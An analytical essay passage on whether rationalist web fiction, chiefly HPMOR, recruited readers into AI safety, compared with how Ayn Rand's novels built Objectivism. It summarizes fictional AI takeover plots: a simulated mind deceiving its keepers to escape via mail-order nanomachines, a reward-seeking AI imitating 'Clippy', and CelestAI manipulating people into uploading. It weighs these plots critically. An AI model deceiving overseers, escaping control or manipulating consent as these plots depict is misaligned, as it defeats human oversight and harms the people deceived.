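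The link to AI safety is much weaker around the serials that make money. In a 2014 review, Juho Snellman called *Worm* the first web serial he had seen that felt like a business instead of a hobby. McCrae, who wrote *Worm*, gave the chapters away and took donations, and many serial writers now rely on monthly payments through the website Patreon. Doof Media's *We've Got WARD* (2020), a weekly podcast about the sequel to *Worm*, raises money the same way. Fans can pay for more of a story they like for years without hearing about AI risk.

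### Who reads the stories but stays out of the community

Most new serials now appear on Royal Road, a large site where fantasy adventures are especially popular. People in the LessWrong thread on publishing say that *Mother of Learning* is the site's top story of all time and that *Worth the Candle* has many readers who know nothing about rationality. One of them said that a large share of rational fiction readers use Royal Road, but only a very small share of the site's users want rational fiction; *Mother of Learning* therefore can't have reached the top through the genre's fans alone.

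By McCrae's figures, his site had received almost 47 million views by late 2018. *Worm* has about 300 chapters, each on its own page, so that equals roughly 157,000 complete readings. If the rationalist community, in the broadest sense, had 20,000 members and 29% of them had finished *Worm*, as in the 2016 survey, they would account for 5,800 of those readings, or less than 4%. If half the views came from people who reread the story or gave up on it, the share would still be about 7%. The community's size is a guess, but it would have to be many times larger to supply most of the readers.

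Slate Star Codex's *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019) reports that only 13% of commenters on Alexander's blog identified as rationalists, and that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented there. The figure doesn't cover readers of *Unsong*, his comic novel about angels, but they are unlikely to identify as rationalists at a higher rate than people who comment on his blog.

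Some writers are outsiders too. *On Rationality and Such* (Gagne, 2014) discusses rationality in the stories Stefan Gagne publishes online. A commenter told Gagne that he had linked to an explanation of rationalism, the philosophical school, when he meant rationality. He cheerfully admitted that he was "definitely not an expert" but appreciated rationality all the same. HPMOR also has readers like this. On Quarter to Three, a forum mainly about video games, someone who had never thought much of fan fiction praised the escape from Azkaban and Hermione's trial, complained about the final confrontation, and asked for other fan fiction as good. The person who replied recommended *Worm* rather than the Sequences.

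### Does the genre recruit?

The best figure comes from the 2014 census, in which 385 people had found LessWrong through HPMOR and only 17 through all other fiction. *Luminosity* was four years old by then, and *Worm* had recently had more than a million views in a single month. The figure is old and predates Wales's *Worth the Candle*. It also leaves out anyone who became interested in AI through a story but never visited LessWrong.

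Still, the gap is so large that clever characters and consistent rules can't be the main reason HPMOR brought people in, since *Worm* has both. McCrae, who wrote *Worm*, had no institute to advertise or method to teach. HPMOR's author ran a community and kept telling readers about it. The story also taught techniques under the names LessWrong uses, so a curious reader could look them up and arrive at the Sequences.

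Yudkowsky's recommendations also led readers from his own story to other writers' work. In his December 2013 notes, he asked for donations to MIRI and CFAR but also praised *Worm*, and a reader could start on its 30 volumes without thinking any further about AI.

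## Which online stories argue about AI directly?

Yudkowsky mostly kept AI out of HPMOR, but he and other writers from the same circles have written stories in which AI, or something very like it, is central to the plot. The best of them make an abstract argument much easier to follow. They also make it tempting to treat invented events as evidence, a mistake Yudkowsky warned about years before he began HPMOR.

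### A message from slow aliens

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) contains almost no AI, because human beings play that part. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256. One star changes each second, and the timing makes sense only from Earth. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 bits.

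Scientists have ten years to study the data before the next batch arrives. They notice that it approximately repeats every 32 bits and every 16,384 bits, so they arrange it in a grid and eventually interpret it as a picture of objects in five dimensions. They show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit data already seen. Later grids are further frames of a film. By the third frame, the scientists have a fairly good theory of how things move in another universe.

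In the story, people conclude that they are living in a simulation, and that the aliens running it are slow and not very bright. Three days for the aliens are half a billion years for humanity. People study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and solve their version of protein folding. They then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that came in the mail, which produces tiny machines that people can control. The story describes an AI's escape from the AI's point of view, and by this point many readers will be hoping it succeeds.

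One of the two arguments here is about data. Yudkowsky agrees with people who have told him that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data, but he thinks the limit is far higher than they imagine. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one theory among about a million, and a few frames of video contain millions of bits, though many are redundant. He concludes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

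Yudkowsky means only that the AI would have thought of general relativity, which is a less extravagant claim than it sounds. The AI couldn't confirm the theory from webcam footage, because near the Earth's surface its predictions differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit also assumes infinite computing power to search through every possible theory, which no real AI will have.

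The other argument, about speed, is stronger. The story's speed ratio is about 60 billion to one, but a mind that thought only a million times faster than its keepers would still have about 8,000 years to plan during three of their days.

The rest depends on Yudkowsky's control of events. He admits one contrivance, that the hardware melts whenever people in the story try to build a powerful AI, because otherwise no humans would be left to tell the story about. He doesn't point out the others he needs: humanity sticks to one secret plan for half a billion years, the aliens' laboratories make proteins to order, and nobody examines the vials. Yudkowsky then settles the outcome with the sentence "They never suspected a thing." These details give a doubter no new reason to believe that faster and cleverer minds would find some way out, and a reader who already believes it doesn't need them.

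LessWrong users were still linking to the story in December 2025. Arthur Frost adapted it for Rational Animations' 2024 video *That Alien Message*, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script. Nobody seems to have recorded how many people either version persuaded.

### Unwelcome kindness

*Three Worlds Collide*, the 2009 story that half of LessWrong's 2016 survey respondents had finished, is about whether intelligent beings must end up with the same values. *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved* summarizes the plot, in which a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters have art and empathy, and consider it a sacred duty to eat their own conscious children. The Super Happy People are much more powerful, abhor all suffering, and want to stop the Babyeaters and remove pain from humanity. Neither species is an AI, but the Super Happy People raise the same problem as a powerful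 AI that is sincerely kind by standards people didn't choose.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity submits to the change. In the other, which he called the "True Ending", the crew destroys a human world of 15 billion people to keep the Super Happies away from the rest. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions was to prefer the ending he had meant to be worse. One reader who commented at the time said the story had moved them further towards the Super Happies. Another thought he had made the aliens' case well but treated their ending unfairly by giving it one dull instalment and the other ending two exciting ones.

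Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) sets a similar problem in a computer game. As TV Tropes describes it, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online My Little Pony game. Hanna, an AI expert who runs the game studio, builds an AI called CelestAI and gives it one goal, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI needs people's consent before it can upload their minds into the game, but it understands them so well that it can arrange events until almost anyone would agree.

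*Friendship is Optimal* illustrates well how an AI can do what its maker asked when the request was slightly wrong. Hanna, the maker, cares about people and gets most of the goal right, yet the result horrifies many readers. Others like it. TV Tropes reports that some had to be told the story was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment, and a reader on a science fiction forum argued that its humanity had been absurdly lucky, since most people survive and get what they value. Readers who object have to say what is wrong with a future in which everyone is content, which is harder than objecting to killer robots. But readers who finish the story wanting to live in that future haven't learned to worry about AI.

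Iceman, whose LessWrong posts also include *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), thanked the site's users for helping to edit the story. Those users were therefore involved with the story before it could have brought anyone to the site.

### A takeover with citations

Gwern Branwen, who had analysed HPMOR's reviews, tried to make a takeover story more rigorous in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) by linking its technical claims to published research. In the story, a researcher reruns an experiment because a reviewer wants error bars, and the experiment produces an AI that seeks reward. The AI comes across stories about "Clippy", an AI that takes over the world. It works out that acting like Clippy would bring it far more reward, and does so. Branwen wanted to show that this could happen with only the kinds of neural network researchers already knew about.

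The links impressed some LessWrong readers and annoyed others. One felt "mild existential terror" at how many there were. Another called them a Gish gallop, a debating trick in which someone overwhelms an opponent with many weak arguments. A third replied that this was unfair, because the links supported successive steps of one argument. A reader who checked a link about MuZero, a game-playing program, complained that the paper didn't show what Branwen implied, and another reader disputed that.

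Even perfect citations could only show that each part of the scenario was possible, not that the parts would work together as they do in the plot. A reader who had programmed supercomputers thought it absurd that Clippy could spread itself across rented machines and keep anything like its original speed. Others doubted the final stage, because new machines need factories and people who noticed the attack could shut down the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes.

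Branwen considered printing the story twice, first without links and then with them, so that readers would first dismiss it as made-up jargon and then discover that many of the papers were real. He settled for hiding the links until readers point at them or reach the end, which at least lets people notice which parts they found believable before seeing any evidence.

### Obedient machines

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has used fiction to explore corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. His earlier Crystal trilogy has an AI narrator, one of several competing goals that share a robot's mind. His 2025 novel, *Red Heart*, is a spy thriller. According to Apple Books, its hero, Chen Bai, poses as an alignment expert to get into a secret Chinese laboratory for the CIA, where he meets Yunna, the first artificial general intelligence.

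A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog, in a post also titled *Red Heart* (2025), found the novel more realistic than the first Crystal book, though Harms mostly puts the story ahead of the analysis. The reviewer, who also posted the review on LessWrong, thought the novel gave a decent picture of how corrigibility would work if someone got it right. But Harms implies, without much justification, that humanity may have to give up on letting large numbers of people influence the leading AI. *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms*, written by a friend of Harms, praises him for avoiding the two obvious endings, utopia and extinction.

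Harms believes that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, because any other goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off. When Wilbin interviewed him in October 2025, no benchmarks or training runs had tested this. Readers who find Yunna convincing have therefore seen his hypothesis applied only under conditions he chose.

*Project Lawful*, also known as *Planecrash*, is a long series of forum posts that Yudkowsky wrote with an author who signs as lintamande. Keltham, a young man from a highly rational version of Earth, dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Cheliax, a medieval country controlled by Hell. As *Review Planecrash* points out, the gods there are superintelligent but can send people only scraps of instruction. Their followers have to work out how to be steered by a mind that can barely communicate with them, which is the alignment problem in reverse. The country's religious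 leader gets emotional only once, when somebody finally explains corrigibility to her as well as she could have.

The story also includes lectures on logic and probability. One reader in the thread *ProjectLawful.com Eliezer's latest story past 1M words* said it gave them a much deeper understanding of these ideas. But it is hundreds of thousands of words longer than HPMOR and sexually explicit, so people are unlikely to give it to olympiad winners. Even fans who commented on *Review Planecrash* wished for a version half or a third as long.

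### Why detail misleads

Yudkowsky first named the fallacy of "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He explained it in October 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated the films as something like history, as if a war with machines had already happened on another planet, though they didn't believe the films were prophecies.

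Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. Somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that an author can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. He shows how badly a story would read if it kept the probabilities, with a hero whose weapon has a 30% probability of being a titanium sword, 20% of being a crowbar and 45% of being a black discus.

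Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but also less likely, because two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. People often judge the combination to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause.

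The escape in *That Alien Message* has about six steps. If each had an 80% chance of working once the previous ones had, the whole plan would succeed only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). But an AI could try more than one plan. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance, at least one would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). People who worry about AI usually have the second calculation in mind, while critics of the stories have the first. They disagree about whether the plans would fail for the same reasons and whether an AI would get another chance after people had caught it once, and a story about a single successful plan can't settle either question.

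### The case for telling stories anyway

In February 2009 a reader of *Three Worlds Collide* complained that they agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading it, which seemed to them "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality". The economist Robin Hanson, who blogged alongside Yudkowsky, said he would rather get his moral arguments from academic philosophers, whose style leaves less room for sneaky persuasion.

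Yudkowsky argued in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was a valid argument against slavery as well as an effective one, because it made readers feel what slavery did to people. He also thought abstract arguments were easier to abuse, since anyone can write that slavery is good for slaves, but it is much harder to write a believable story in which that is true.

This defence works better for values than for predictions. A reader's horror at CelestAI is evidence of what that reader wants from the future, but not of whether anyone will build such an AI. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, saying he had always been of two minds about publishing longer fiction about the future because even honest stories can get past a reader's critical faculties.

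Stories can also explain how an AI might fail. "The AI will optimise a proxy for what we value" means little to most people, but they can understand Hanna's instruction about ponies in a minute. Readers can then look outside the story to find out whether real AI systems have the same weakness.

The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a fictional story, where they had expected evidence. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. A commenter in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replied that Yudkowsky's love of metaphors makes his arguments look worse but no less relevant. Transformer's reviewer thought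 the book's parables often got the point across but were needlessly self-referential.

In Yudkowsky's 2025 dialogue between two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, Klurl gives supposedly hypothetical examples of how living creatures might behave, and they turn out to match the planet the robots visit. One LessWrong user thought this was cheating because it made narrow predictions look more reliable than they are. Another replied that Klurl denies several times that he can predict so precisely. Both could be right, since readers may remember the successful guesses and forget the denials.

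Some of the criticism goes beyond Yudkowsky. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) argues that speculation about AI influences research and drives the industry's practices, helped by vague assumptions and opportunism. In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, the novelist Ken Liu (2026) welcomes the genre's inability to predict and discusses science fiction as a source of modern myths. That view suits a novelist who only wants readers better than a writer who hopes those readers will change their careers.

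### Did fan fiction create the worry about AI?

*Noosphere89's Shortform* claims that a major influx of people worried about AI came from HPMOR and Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal*, and that much of the LessWrong case for doom therefore rests on fan fiction. The post gives no figures. The 2014 census fits the claim about HPMOR but not the one about *Friendship Is Optimal*. That story was two years old by then, but hardly anyone had found LessWrong through fiction other than HPMOR. *Red Heart* can't have had much effect yet either. When *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* appeared, the novel had one review on Goodreads, while the first Crystal book had 81.

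It also wouldn't follow that the worry is mistaken, since people can learn of a danger from a bad source and later find good reasons to believe in it. Noosphere89 softened the claim after another user called it clearly false. A third user, a self-described "doomer", had deliberately never read HPMOR so that fiction wouldn't influence what they thought about AI.

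## How did Ayn Rand's novels recruit for Objectivism?

Ayn Rand, a Russian-born American novelist who died in 1982, built a movement from the readers of two of her novels. Followers of her philosophy, Objectivism, believe that people should live by reason and pursue their own interests, that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, and that laissez-faire capitalism is the only moral economic system. Her case is useful for judging HPMOR because historians and pollsters have had decades to find out what became of her readers.

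*The Fountainhead* (1943) is about Howard Roark, an architect who refuses to design buildings in any way but his own. In an essay for *Skeptic* magazine, Michael Shermer writes that the publisher first printed only 7,500 copies. Reviews were harsh and the book spread mostly by word of mouth, but half a million copies were in circulation by 1950. In *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), inventors and industrialists get tired of supporting a society that despises them. One by one, they follow the physicist John Galt to a hidden valley, and the economy collapses without them.

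### From fan mail to lectures

*Radicals for Capitalism*, Tran's history thesis, which draws on Rand's papers, describes how readers of *Atlas Shrugged* became students of her philosophy. The novel sold 125,000 copies within a year, and young admirers sent Rand many letters. In 1959 she used this fan mail to start a mailing list for lectures on her philosophy. She and her helpers also advertised in the Sunday *New York Times* and put postcards by hand into copies of her books, so readers who had just finished one knew where to learn more.

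The lecturer was Nathaniel Branden, a Canadian who had met Rand in 1950 while studying psychology. His Nathaniel Branden Institute began with 12 students in 1957 or 1958. It had attracted 500 by 1960, and by the end of 1963 it had 3,000 students and a mailing list of more than 20,000 names. By then people in over 30 cities were taking the courses on tape. Branden was proud that a hundred people would sit round a tape recorder to hear a lecture on the theory of knowledge.

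The main course lasted twenty weeks. The institute expected students to agree with the essentials already and discouraged them from challenging the lecturer, though Rand often appeared at the end to answer questions. It also sold the Romantic music that Rand approved of and organised dances, concerts, film screenings and fashion shows, so a student could spend most of their free time with people who had read the same two books.

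Rand wanted young people to publicise Objectivism but not to speak for it. When someone at the University of Houston tried to offer a course on it, her lawyer sent a letter of warning. She much preferred John Bales, a Yale student. He had failed to get her views included in a campus forum, so he bought 100 copies of one of her pamphlets and set up a booth outside the bookshop.

Only a small share of readers enrolled in the lectures. The two novels had sold at least 625,000 copies by late 1958, more than 200 for each student enrolled in 1963, and both kept selling in between. HPMOR's share was similar, since about one reader in 500 named the story in the 2013 LessWrong census. But twenty weeks of lectures take much more commitment than a questionnaire, and several people may read one copy of a book.

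### Heroes and speeches

Rand's heroes explain her philosophy at length. Roark defends himself in court with a speech on the rights of creators, and Galt takes over the radio to give the nation a speech that runs about sixty pages. Anyone who finishes *Atlas Shrugged* has therefore read the doctrine and knows whether they agree with it before they see a postcard.

The heroes also gave readers someone to copy. In many of the letters that Tran read, fans thank Rand for putting into words what they already half believed. One claimed to have stopped being an "altruist and socialist" overnight. In a 1963 study of young conservatives, Edward Cain described the typical follower as a student who imagines that Galt might invite him to the valley, and who has long despised classmates for copying his chemistry reports. Harry's opinion of Hogwarts would probably appeal to the same kind of student.

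One minor character shows readers how to convert. The "Wet Nurse" is a young man fresh from college, and the steel magnate Hank Rearden at first despises him for having no firm beliefs. He gradually comes to admire Rearden, tries to warn him of a government plot, and dies in his arms. According to Tran, he is the only character who crosses from the wrong side to the right one, and the only one who is noticeably young. He changes his mind largely because of Rearden's example, whereas Draco, who has a similar part in HPMOR, changes his because of an experiment.

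Rand was also much less fair to her villains than Yudkowsky was to Quirrell. Most of them are cowards or frauds, which makes it easy to side with the heroes but doesn't prepare a reader to argue with a well-informed socialist. Some admirers noticed how dependent on her ideas they had become. A fan named Howard McConnell told Rand that he could no longer think outside her philosophy, and wondered how much of what he said was "simply a reflection of Ayn Rand".

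### The inner circle and the break of 1968

Rand's closest followers jokingly called themselves the Collective. They included Branden and his wife Barbara, the philosopher Leonard Peikoff and the economist Alan Greenspan. Rand and Branden were having a secret affair, with the consent of both their spouses. In 1968 Rand learned that he was also involved with another woman, and expelled him. His institute closed, and many Objectivists left.

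A good number of them went into politics, though Rand had taught that a change in philosophy must come first. When a young man at a meeting in 1961 demanded practical plans, she told him, "This is a philosophical movement." She rejected the libertarians, who want government to do as little as possible, and thought they had plagiarised her ideas. But her largest political effect may have been on their movement. It started to grow in about 1969, by which time her movement's taped lectures had reached some 80 cities. Boaz, who worked for decades at the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the lectures an important contribution to libertarianism's growth.

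Rand left her estate to Peikoff, who founded the Ayn Rand Institute with the businessman Ed Snider in 1985. A few years later the institute broke with the philosopher David Kelley. Peikoff held that Objectivism was a "closed system", consisting of what Rand had written, while Kelley thought others could revise and extend it. In 1990 Kelley started a rival organisation, now called the Atlas Society.

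### Free books and essay contests

The Ayn Rand Institute set out to reach students. *The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand*, by Kelley, mentions essay contests and campus clubs as the institute's original methods. Contestants write about one of Rand's novels for a cash prize, so they have to study the book closely and have a reason to present its argument favorably. The institute also offers teachers free copies for their classes and says it has given away several million, which is hundreds of times as many books as Samin and Yagudin together planned to give to olympiad students.

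Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of either programme. The number of copies given away shows only how many teachers accepted free books, and the number of contest entries partly reflects the size of the prizes. The free books would be worth studying because a class set also reaches pupils who would never have chosen the novel. Researchers could compare the later views of pupils whose teachers received books with those of similar pupils whose teachers requested them too late.

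*In the Ayn Rand Archive* (Burns, 2017) describes Burns's nearly eight years of work in Rand's papers, which the institute holds and which she calls "carefully guarded". Controlling access to these papers can make independent research on Rand's movement harder, whatever the institute's reasons.

### How many libertarians credit Rand?

The best-known figures come from a 1988 poll in the libertarian magazine Liberty. Its editors sent questionnaires to 200 randomly chosen subscribers and got 62 back. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how important each thinker on a list had been to their intellectual development, whether or not they agreed with that thinker.

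| | Average rating | Gave a 5 | Gave a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayn Rand | 4.02 | 60% | 12% |
| Murray Rothbard, economist | 3.93 | 44% | 3% |
| Ludwig von Mises, economist | 3.65 | – | – |
| Respondent's father | 3.10 | – | – |

Rand came first, well ahead of the respondents' own fathers. Respondents also disagreed more about her than about Rothbard, since one in eight said she had mattered little or not at all. If the 62 respondents were a random sample of subscribers, the true share giving her a 5 would probably be between 48% and 72%. But more than two-thirds of the people who received the questionnaire didn't return it, and Rand's admirers may have been more likely to answer.

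The subscribers weren't typical libertarians either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How influential was James Buchanan among libertarians?* says the magazine was for activists, such as people who worked at think tanks or for the Libertarian Party. Like Open Philanthropy's survey of people in longtermist work, the poll therefore misses people who drifted away. Someone who loved *Atlas Shrugged* at 17 and lost interest at 20 would not have subscribed. The poll also can't be compared directly with the LessWrong census, in which a fifth to a quarter of respondents came through HPMOR, because Liberty asked what had influenced people, not what had first brought them in.

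R. W. Bradford, the magazine's publisher, tried to find out who had given the most extreme answers to invented dilemmas. He found that 21 of the 62 had put a parent's rights above saving a baby from starvation or a deadly diet. They rated Rand 4.43 on average, against 3.79 from everyone else. But they also gave higher ratings to Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who defended free markets mostly by their results, so the gap doesn't show that Rand's novels had taught them to apply a principle whatever the consequences.

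Boaz traced a bigger claim, that *Atlas Shrugged* is the second most influential book after the Bible, to a much weaker 1991 survey of Book-of-the-Month Club members. Of the 5,000 people who received it, 2,032 replied, and 778 of those named at least one book that had influenced their lives. The Bible got 166 mentions and *Atlas Shrugged* got 17, or about 2% of the people who named a book. The novel has sold 10 million copies by the Ayn Rand Institute's count. Boaz admires it, so he had no motive to play down its success.

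Individual careers better show what the novels could do. Robert Poole was an aerospace engineer before he helped buy the libertarian magazine Reason and run it from his house. He became a policy analyst to learn how think tanks worked, and in 1978 he opened the Reason Foundation. Poole calls Rand's influence the most important factor in its creation. It took him more than eight years to make a living this way, so a survey soon after he read the books would have missed the result.

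### Readers who moved on

In her 2009 book *Goddess of the Market*, Burns called Rand's work "a gateway drug to life on the right". The description fits readers who kept Rand's general outlook but dropped her more specific views. In Cato Unbound's *The Winnowing of Ayn Rand* (2010), the philosopher Roderick Long says he found Rand at about 15 and that she set him on the path to his career. He has since come to disagree with her on many points, but he is still a libertarian and an admirer of Aristotle, Rand's favourite philosopher.

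The financial crisis also brought in readers whom no institute had recruited. As governments rescued banks, sales of *Atlas Shrugged* rose and a Facebook group formed to say that the plot was coming true. Brian Doherty, a historian of libertarianism, asked in Reason (2009) whether these new readers would accept Rand's radicalism. Many of them probably just wanted a book that matched their views on bailouts. HPMOR's influence is similarly hard to separate from the effect of events, because the progress of AI has made far more people worry about it than any story could.

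### The charge that it became a cult

Rothbard, who came second in Liberty's poll, spent some time in Rand's circle in the 1950s. His essay *The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult* (Mises Institute, 1972) described what he saw as the marks of a cult: a guru who creates the creed and has the last word on what it means, and followers who owe the guru complete loyalty. In *My Break With Branden and the Rand Cult* (1989), he added that the threat of expulsion is one of the most powerful ways to control members. Rothbard had a grudge because Branden had accused him of plagiarism, but his letters from before that quarrel describe the group in much the same terms, so he didn't invent the cult charge to get even.

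The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2010 post for Econlib, quotes Anne Heller's biography of Rand on how Nathaniel Branden put pressure on members of the circle. Branden was therapist to many of them, and he sometimes revealed what they had told him in sessions. Barbara Branden recalled that by the early 1960s he was "constantly denouncing" people, and that this hurt them more than Rand's criticism did because he was everybody's therapist.

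Objectivists have several replies. One *Liberty* reader wrote in 1988 that accepting Objectivism means valuing independent thought, and that nobody should judge it by "a few idiots" who had made it into a religion. James Valliant, who studied Rand's private journals, blames Branden for the atmosphere and believes he screened her visitors and letters without her knowledge. In *Comments on Jennifer Burns's Goddess of the Market*, the psychologist Edwin Locke, an Objectivist who knew Rand's circle, calls Burns's book fundamentally flawed and negative in tone, though he praises two pages on what Rand's philosophy means to people.

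The first of these replies is fair to the great majority of readers, who never met Rand or attended a lecture. Valliant's is less convincing, because the trouble continued after Branden was gone. Caplan, in *Intellectual Autobiography of Bryan Caplan*, remembers "true believer" hysteria at an Objectivist conference in 1989, soon after the institute turned on Kelley. He was 18 and had just enjoyed a week with Rothbard and other opinionated libertarians, so he wasn't just put off by firm views.

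### Yudkowsky's warning

Yudkowsky published *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, one of the Sequences, in December 2007, more than two years before he began HPMOR. In it he asked how a movement that praised reason and individualism could end up expelling people for disagreeing. Shermer had blamed Rand's belief in absolute certainty, which he said science never offers. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that chemists are about as certain as anyone can be that atoms exist, and they haven't become a cult.

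Yudkowsky thought the causes were ordinary. Admirers praised Rand, she enjoyed it too much to stop them, and the praise grew. She had fled Soviet Russia and hated authority, but it was harder for her to object to her own. When the movement split in 1968, the moderates were the most likely to leave. The people who remained were on average more devoted than the group had been before, and there were fewer critics to restrain them. He called this "evaporative cooling", after the way a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. Kelley's departure fits this pattern, since he took with him people who wanted Objectivism to stay open to revision.

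Yudkowsky argued that praising rationality doesn't make people rational, just as a sign saying "Cold" doesn't cool a refrigerator that isn't plugged in. Followers who have to justify their beliefs by reason can still take whatever the leader says and find reasons for it. He also argued that no real science could stop at what one dead person knew, and that Rand should have told her followers, "Study science, not just me!"

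The "closed system" is easier to defend than he allows. Peikoff could say he was only settling what the word "Objectivism" meant, and that people were free to discover new truths as long as they didn't call them by that name. But that doesn't explain why an institute devoted to reason had to break with a philosopher over the meaning of a word.

Readers found mistakes in the essay. Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he knew, Rand wasn't particularly good at mathematics. A commenter quoted Barbara Branden's biography, in which Rand recalls a teacher saying it would be a crime for her not to study mathematics. A reply on LessWrong, *In Defense of Ayn Rand* (2012), defends her as a person but declines to defend the "cultish nature" of her followers. Another commenter recommended having no fixed ideas, and somebody added, as a joke, "Except the Sequences, which are canon." Yudkowsky's own argument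 implies that knowing about the danger of cultishness wouldn't protect his readers from it.

### Rand and Yudkowsky compared

| | Rand | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Author's role | Final authority on the philosophy | Founder, whom members often contradict in public |
| Doctrine in the fiction | Nearly all of it, in speeches | Methods of reasoning, but very little about AI |
| Next step for readers | Postcards, then lectures | Links to LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR |
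| Splits | Expulsions in 1968 and around 1989 | Some small splinter groups, but no general break |
| Admirers with power | Greenspan, the politician Paul Ryan | Emmett Shear, founders of AI companies |

The two writers are most alike in whom they attracted and how. Both wrote very long novels in which a brilliant outsider is right and most of the people in charge are fools, and both told readers where to go next. Rand's experience shows that such a readership can produce a few thousand committed people, and that they can start institutions that last for decades.

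Some influential admirers of Rand and Yudkowsky also did things that seem at odds with the writers' ideas. Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve for 18 years, setting interest rates for a government that Rand thought should leave the economy alone. Some of Yudkowsky's readers founded companies that build the technology he wants to stop. In Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, a critic of rationalist writing acknowledges its "outsized influence in Silicon Valley", but that needn't mean that Silicon Valley does what the writers recommend. Greenspan also isn't a clear case of recruitment by novel, because he met Rand through his first wife, years before *Atlas Shrugged* came out.

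Rand's novels and HPMOR differ most in what they had to achieve. *Atlas Shrugged* could make someone an Objectivist by itself, because becoming one mostly meant agreeing with Galt's speech. HPMOR has no such speech about AI, so a reader who agrees with all of it still has to find the argument elsewhere, accept it, and usually learn a good deal of mathematics or programming before they can act on it. Rand's success at spreading a philosophy is therefore poor evidence that HPMOR could produce researchers.

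AI safety also depends much less on Yudkowsky than Objectivism did on Rand. An Objectivist who fell out with Rand in 1965 lost access to the movement's lectures and dances, probably lost most of their friends, and could no longer speak for the philosophy. A researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about nearly everything can work on AI safety at a university or a large company, with colleagues who have never read his fiction.

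## Did the story spread a culture along with its ideas?

Critics of HPMOR say that its readers took on a manner and a set of values as well as some methods of reasoning. They say teenagers who love the story also learn to look down on ordinary people and their institutions, to expect progress from a few geniuses, to treat death as an enemy, and to trust Yudkowsky on subjects far outside the book, and that some of these teenagers took those attitudes into AI safety. Yudkowsky did offer his readers more than a novel. The preface on FanFiction.Net advertised fan art and job openings, and promised a keyword for HPMOR readers on the dating site OKCupid.

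Two polemical essays from September and October 2026 make the charge most loudly. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, lists a "Harry Potter fanfic used as a recruiting pipeline" among the oddities of a subculture whose alumni staff AI labs and safety institutes. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, says a "fan fiction author" started the cult. The podcast *HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality*, also from 2026, is mocking too, but its host reads the chapters closely. In its fourth episode, *The EA Stands For Ethical Arbitrage*, Anthea says it is important to her to bring more than snark to the subject. The most detailed criticism of the text still comes from su3su2u1 and from LessWrong users, many of them fans.

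### Ordinary people and rare geniuses

Harry's contempt for others starts with his parents in chapter 1. While they argue about magic, he decides that both of them are "just hopeless", and a little later he tells himself, "I'm better than Dad." su3su2u1 calls this attitude "nerd elitism" and finds it throughout the book. Harry explicitly dismisses Ron, the hero's best friend in Rowling's novels, as useless. He also divides the world into real people and "NPCs", the non-player background characters in a game. Wizarding institutions seem to justify his contempt. Politicians decide who is guilty of a crime, and a system of blood debts puts Harry practically above the law.

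Quirrell is harsher still. He tells Harry that he will "think less fondly of commonplace idiots" once he has lost something dear to their folly. But Quirrell is the villain, and Yudkowsky warns in his preface that darker characters may give untrustworthy advice and that not everything Harry does is "a lesson in wisdom". Yudkowsky also told Gretta that Harry's parents are nice and that Harry doesn't realise it. His mother, for example, says she doesn't want to win the argument, only for her husband to trust her. Some readers notice this without being told. Anthea introduced two friends to the story in the podcast's first episode, *A Podcast of Very Low Probability*, and according to the episode notes there was "a surprising level of empathy" for Harry's mother.

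Yudkowsky says he tried to make every character "awesome", including Draco's thuggish followers Crabbe and Goyle, who as children saw plays featuring a pair of sinister henchmen and think that's who they should be. This is a fair answer for individual characters, but not for the institutions, which stay foolish to the end so that Harry can outwit them.

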